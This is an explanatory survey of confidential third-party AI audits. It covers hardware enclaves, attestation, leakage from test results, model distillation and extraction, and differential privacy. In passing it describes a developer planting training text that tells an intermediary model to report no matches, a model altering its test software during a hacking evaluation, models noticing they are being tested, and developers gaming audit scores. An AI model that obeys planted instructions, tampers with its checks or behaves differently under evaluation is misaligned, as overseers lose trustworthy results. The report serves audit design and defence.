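*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for such situations. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second processor that can verify claims about what the chip has done, such as a model's score on an agreed test. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secrets, including its signing key. The design would be open source, and all sides would monitor the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

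### Known weaknesses and the replies to them

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI calls existing enclaves a useful extra layer of defence but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It also says the technology lacks security certifications. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing clues such as timing and by interfering with the surrounding machine.

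Defenders of enclaves reply that manufacturers can fix such flaws once they know about them, and that attestation lets users refuse machines without the fix. An audit enclave may also exist for only a few hours, which gives an attacker little time. These are fair points, but they don't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows.

Whoever hosts the enclave is in a position to attack it. A hardware flaw could expose the developer's weights if the auditor is the host, or the auditor's prompts if the developer is. Leaked prompts are usually easier to replace than leaked weights, so a developer has a good argument for hosting the test itself. But the auditor's secrets would then be on a machine run by the kind of administrator ANSSI warns about. A neutral host seems the best compromise, if the developer will accept one.

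Recent break-ins have involved software more than chips. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) examines attacks on companies that run AI models in enclaves to protect their customers' prompts. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another, attackers used a flaw in the software inside the enclave.

Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these services. Volunteers had read the public code months before the attack but noticed only part of one weakness. Reproducible builds let people check which code is running, but someone still has to find the mistakes in it. An audit enclave should be easier to secure than a public service, because it can run less software and needs to accept connections from only two parties.

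### Attestable Audits and checking the deployed model

The steps of the 2026 pilot don't include a way for customers to check that they are using the model the auditors tested. Schnabl and colleagues' design adds one:

1. The developer sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the test, together with the result. The statement goes into a public log.
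2. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another enclave. This enclave hashes the weights and stops if they don't match the log.
3. With each reply, the customer gets a signed statement that links the reply to the model and its audit result.

A customer who got a harmful reply could show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. Zero-knowledge proofs can also link replies to a tested model, but they take many times more computing than generating the replies. The hardware version needs much less computing, though the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves.

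Some developers are considering secure hardware for reasons other than confidential testing. A white paper from Anthropic sets out principles for enclaves that protect customers' messages, the model, or both. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. To save memory, they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including the multiple-choice test MMLU.

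| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU, mostly because the enclave had no GPU. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio for the processors without an enclave.

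Even this slow system is much faster than secure inference. At 1.84 tokens per second, it would answer 1,000 prompts with 500-token replies in about three days and cost $29, while secure inference would take years. If it kept that speed on long texts, a hacking attempt of 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours instead of almost a year.

The lower accuracy is a bigger concern for a safety audit, since a compressed model may seem less capable than the one on sale. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. This prevents a different model from being substituted, but the two versions may still behave differently. An enclave with a GPU could avoid the problem for models that fit in its memory.

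They also suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each of three independent systems, the chance of breaking all three, and so faking every result, is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The chance of breaking at least one, and so stealing the prompts or weights, is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

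### Looking inside a model without taking the weights

An enclave can also let an auditor study a model's internal calculations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that testing only a model's replies can't reliably detect suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove. Its design gives auditors a standard set of measurements from inside the model, but not the weights, and controls how much information can leave the enclave.

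A 2026 experiment by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain measured how much this kind of access slows a model. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs and recorded numbers passing between the model's layers. The experiment used enclaves from Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave added 33 to 38% to the running time, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use.

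The difference comes from the link between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU calculates at full speed inside an enclave, but the system has to encrypt everything that crosses this link. Normally the GPU replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, so the processor sends only one command. The measuring tool has to interrupt that sequence to copy numbers out, so the processor sends hundreds of separate instructions instead.

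Giving up the recording makes runs much slower even without an enclave. In one set of measurements, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the measuring tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could keep the recording for most layers.

Other organisations could use the same approach to make their own AI systems accountable. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies it to public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications. The paper cites a Microsoft service whose attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. With a similar policy, an AI auditor could detect whether a developer had changed the system prompt after the test.

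### A language model as the intermediary

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google, proposes that a capable language model could act as the trusted third party. Each side would give the model its secrets, and the model would answer a question they had agreed on. Strict rules would limit what information goes in and out, and the model would keep nothing afterwards.

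This would allow comparisons that are hard to write as a formula, such as finding the paraphrased test items that private set protocols miss. The model could also grade essays or check whether an auditor's prompts stay within the agreed subject.

A language model alone can't keep its inputs secret from its operator or provide evidence of what it computed, so Duddu and He run the model inside an enclave. They want a system that does its task correctly, protects the inputs, leaves the model useful for other work, provides evidence of what ran, adds little overhead and can serve many parties. In their comparison with cryptography, language models alone and existing forms of private inference, only their design meets all six requirements. Because they were assessing their own design, the result needs outside testing.

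The two sides must then trust the model as well as the chip. A language model can classify a case wrongly, and one side can try to manipulate it. For example, a developer could add a sentence to its training documents that instructs the model to report no matches. If the model's weights are public, both sides can examine it, but the developer can also test such sentences on its own copy until one works. If the weights are secret, one side may suspect that the model is biased towards the other. Allowing only a yes or no as output limits how much a manipulated model can leak, but the answer could still be wrong.

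### Models spread over many machines

The 2026 pilot needed only one GPU with 80 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter, or at least 13 such GPUs, plus memory for prompts. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, protected GPUs couldn't yet share the work of running one model. The GLM-5.1 experiment used eight protected GPUs, but the largest models need several machines.

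Every processor and GPU in such a group must supply an attestation report, and the two sides need software that checks all the reports before it releases any weights or prompts. The chips must also encrypt the data they exchange, both within a machine and between machines. *Double Blind Evals* names groups of machines with encrypted connections as the next step, along with a way to hide the model's architecture. Petrie and colleagues mention that Amazon was developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

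Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its timing. Trask and colleagues warn that the pattern of communication between GPUs could reveal details of the model. The pattern might also reveal something about the prompts, because an operator who sees which machines are busy could work out which experts a mixture-of-experts model is using. Sending dummy traffic would hide the pattern but slow the model down.

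For the auditor's hacking test, the enclave would have to contain a large model, the software that the model attacks, and a barrier that keeps the model from reaching anything else. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that attestation could help, because a model that changed its test software would alter the hash and halt the machine. But the chip signs hashes taken as the software loads, so a later change would go undetected unless the system kept taking new hashes as it ran. The usual safeguard is for people to watch the model as it works, which is harder when the enclave hides the test from its operator.

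## What do the test results themselves give away?

Secure inference and enclaves can hide the prompts and the weights, but not the agreed result, and sometimes the result is enough to work out a secret. The usual definition of security allows this because it compares a protocol with the imaginary intermediary T, which also hands over the result. Raguso, Falzon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Output*, argue that the definition should also cover what the result gives away.

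A simple example is private set union, a protocol that lists every item either side holds without showing who holds which. A party that enters an empty list gets the other side's whole list. Requiring a minimum list size doesn't prevent this. Suppose one side holds 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other holds 3 and 9. The first side enters 1 and 2 and gets 1, 2, 3 and 9. It then enters 3 and 4 and gets 3, 4 and 9. The items that appear in both results, 3 and 9, are the other side's list.

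### Running a test twice

Suppose an auditor uses PSI-CA to check how many of its passages are in a developer's training data, and the count is 40. The auditor adds one passage and runs the check again. If the count is now 41, the new passage is in the training data. Two runs that each reveal only the agreed count can therefore together reveal whether a particular passage is in the data.

Group accuracies can reveal information about individuals in the same way. In the Census Bureau team's demonstration, the model owner learns how many people in its test records belong to an ethnic group. If the owner repeats the test without one person and the number drops from 12 to 11, that person belongs to the group. When a group is very small, a single run can be enough. If the model's accuracy is 0% for a group of three, anyone who knows that a person is in the group also knows that the model was wrong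 about them.

An auditor that has agreed to see only a total score could still learn the result for each question by submitting one question at a time. If the developer requires at least 1,000 questions, the auditor can run the test twice and replace one question with nonsense the second time. A drop from 712 to 711 suggests that the model had solved the replaced question, though a model that generates its replies partly at random could also lose a point by chance.

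### What intersection sizes reveal about individuals

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study this leak. The attacker enters a list, sees how many items match, then splits the list and tries again. When all or none of a sublist matches, the attacker knows whether each item in it is in the other side's set. In three realistic scenarios, the attacks identified between 2.0 and 72.7 members of that set on average. Hints about which items are likely to match make the attack stronger. In a scenario based on COVID-19 contact tracing, an attack that used such hints found 25.9 tokens (codes that stand for people) of infected patients in 135 runs.

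*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) shows how to split the list when the number of runs is limited. Suppose an attacker has a list of eight people, the first run shows that three match, and one run is left. Entering four of the eight identifies 0.57 people on average, because a group of four seldom contains all three matches or none. Entering only two identifies 0.93 people on average. In tests on advertising records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, with lists of 15,000 to 23,000 buyers, an attack that tolerates some errors could classify most people within 50 runs, with about 6% of its classifications wrong.

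An attacker can succeed without adapting its lists to earlier results. In *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, Falzon and Tang attacked a version of Private Join and Compute using invented data. When 10 of 1,000 items matched, about 133 runs on randomly chosen sublists were enough to find all 10 and the secret value attached to each. An analyst who ran many ordinary queries on the same data could collect the same information without cheating. Google has since expanded the warning that comes with its code to cover repeated runs on the same or similar lists.

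These attacks assume that the other side's list stays the same between runs, which is realistic for an audit because a finished model's training data doesn't change. *DeSIA* (2025) studies a weaker attacker, who sees only a few fixed statistics and can't choose the questions. Someone reading a published table of accuracies by group would be in this position.

### What a model's answers reveal

Someone often has to read the answers in a safety test, because a program may not be able to tell whether a reply would help someone build a weapon. In the 2026 pilot, the auditor's staff read them. The developer then has to consider what a reader could learn about the model.

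The main worry is distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to a joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from US models.

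An audit with 1,000 prompts is 16,000 times smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes. With 500-token replies, it produces only half a million tokens. The hacking test gives away more, because 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would produce 100 million tokens of detailed work on one specialised skill, which a competitor could probably use as training data. Imitating a model also takes fewer queries as methods improve, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025).

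The model's reasoning is more sensitive than its final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the reasoning can contain information the answer leaves out, and that it helps others reproduce the model's abilities. But an auditor has good reason to want it, for instance to see whether the model noticed that it was being tested.

Developers normally look for distillation in their API traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look harmless, so the evidence builds up only over many of them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. A developer that can't see the auditor's prompts can't monitor traffic this way, and would have to limit the number and length of replies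 instead.

These defences could also distort an audit. The US agencies advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. An auditor that tests the deployed model through ordinary customer accounts might look like a distiller and get worse answers than other customers, and so underestimate what the model can do.

Some outputs reveal parts of the model. In its last step, a language model turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than that list, so the scores follow fixed patterns. Suppose a model has two hidden numbers, a and b, and gives its three tokens the scores a, b and a + b. Someone who sees the scores 5, 2, 7 and then 1, 3, 4 can notice that the third score is always the sum of the first two, and conclude that the model has only two hidden numbers.

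*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities to recover the whole final layer of some older OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is far from a full copy, and an auditor that gets only text doesn't have the probabilities this attack used. Developers can also limit how many probabilities they return, and *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives 20 per token as the usual maximum. But auditors need probabilities to run the best statistical test for contamination.

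### What the developer learns from the scores

The developer could also learn a lot about the prompts from the replies. If a reply is a program that exploits a particular flaw, it reveals which flaw the auditor asked about, so the replies should go only to the auditor.

Even a list of passes and failures can reveal what the hidden questions are about. Suppose the developer submits two versions of a model, one of which had no training on web security, and gets a separate result for each hidden question. The questions that only the other version solved are probably about web security. The developer could then train its next model on that subject, and the score would rise without the auditor's prompts ever leaking.

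If the developer can see the questions and only the answer key is secret, it can work out the key from total scores alone. For example, it can change its answer to question 17 from B to C and submit again. If the total rises, C is correct, and if it falls, B was correct. If it stays the same, both are wrong. If the auditor uses a language model as the grader, the developer might also train a copy of the grader and practise against it. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes a way to extract a model's grading ability.

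A developer can also benefit from repeated tests without learning anything about the questions. *Double Blind Evals* mentions a frontier developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best result. Suppose each of 27 versions independently has a 71% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. The highest score would typically be about 3 percentage points too high by luck alone. The auditor can prevent this by having the developer commit to one version before the test, or by publishing every result.

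### Limits on groups, runs and inputs

One defence is to withhold results for small groups and adopt a rule like LinkedIn's against repeating a measurement with only a few entries changed. But a minimum group size can weaken fairness audits, because a model may do worst on small groups and the auditor would get no results for them.

Another defence is to limit the number of runs. Raguso and colleagues warn against basing the limit on the best known attack, because attacks improve. They recommend basing it on a proven minimum number of runs that any attack would need. For example, a count between 0 and 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If every combination of matches is equally likely, finding out which of 1,000 items match takes 1,000 bits, and so at least 100 runs. But finding out whether one particular item matches takes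 only two runs.

People can get round a limit on the number of test runs by using several identities. This is less of a problem when the auditor has signed a contract, though several auditors could still pool their results. A limit of one run also prevents an auditor from repeating a test after finding a bug or getting a puzzling result.

The two sides can also restrict what goes into the protocol. Signed inputs prevent the kind of harvesting that was possible in the genetic tests, but the authority that signs the auditor's prompts has to see them. In a system called PICS, both sides instead commit to their lists and prove that they use the same lists in every run. This would stop an auditor from adding one passage between runs, but it would also make a faulty test item harder to replace. Neither method is enough on its own, because some of the attacks Falzon and Tang describe use only ordinary,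 valid inputs.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can depend on any one item. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to its result, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one item. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) is in R].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with an item in the data as without it. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether the item is in the data. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (2022) proves that their best guess is right at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) of the time. This limit is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5.

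One item changes a count by at most 1. To make the count private, it is enough to add noise from the Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of √2/ε. If the auditor may run the test τ times, the scale has to grow to τ/ε, because otherwise it could average the results and remove most of the noise. For a test with n questions, the noise in the accuracy then has a standard deviation of

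√2 · τ / (ε · n).

With 1,000 questions, one run and ε = 1, the noise added for differential privacy has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Chance variation in a test of this size is about ten times larger, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points when the true accuracy is 70%.

| Questions or people | Chance variation | Noise with one run | Noise with 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
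| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.14 points | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points | 42 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 7.1 points | 212 points |

Noise has little effect on the accuracy of a single large test, but it makes repeated tests of small groups useless. Walton and Lazovich call this added uncertainty the main disadvantage of differential privacy for fairness audits.

An attack can still work if too little noise is added to the results. Falzon and Tang added noise with a standard deviation of 5 to results built from values of up to 1,000, and could still recover every value exactly. Jiang and colleagues allowed 30 runs with a total ε of 1, 5 or 10. Their attack still identified people, though fewer than before. This isn't surprising for the two larger settings, since even ε = 5 allows a guesser to be right 99% of the time.

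The noise also has to be generated where the recipient can't see it, or the recipient could subtract it. SIGuard, a system described in an abstract carried by Security Boulevard (2026), adds noise to a model's predictions while they are still encrypted. The noise made it hard to tell whether an image had been in the training data, and adding it took 1.1 seconds on top of the 3.29 seconds that secure inference took for a small image model.

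Differential privacy is better suited to protecting people and test questions than model weights. It hides whether one item is in a large collection, but the developer's model is a single object, and the auditor wants to measure its overall ability. Adding enough noise to hide the difference between two models would make the score meaningless.

### Total scores or full answers

The developer can reduce the leak further by having the grading done inside the protected computation, so that only a total comes out. For 1,000 prompts with 500-token replies and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the most that each kind of result could contain is:

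| Result | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|
| Total score | About 10 bits |
| Pass or fail for each prompt | 1,000 bits |
| Full text of the replies | About 8 million bits |

Even the full replies contain far fewer bits than the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, which take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. These limits rule out only a complete copy of the weights and don't measure how useful the replies would be for imitating the model.

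Grading inside the computation is simple for multiple-choice questions. For the hacking test, an enclave could run the model's programs against the target software and record which ones succeed. A language model would have to grade essays and advice, and nobody could look at its mistakes.

An auditor that sees only a total of 712 out of 1,000 can't tell whether the model failed the other 288 tasks because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because the grading program had a bug. The difference matters in a test of dangerous abilities, since someone may find a way round a refusal. The auditor also can't see whether the model solved the hardest tasks or only the easy ones, whether it cheated, or whether it came close on the tasks it failed. *Double Blind Evals* notes that many auditors want even more than the model's replies, such as measurements from inside the model.

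A compromise would be to release totals for each type of task, with separate counts for refusals and errors, and let the auditor's staff read a random sample of the replies. If the grader was wrong on 5% of the tasks, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of including at least one of these mistakes, and the developer would reveal only a twentieth of the replies. A sample this small could miss rare but serious failures, so the auditor should also be able to read every reply that the grader marks as dangerous.
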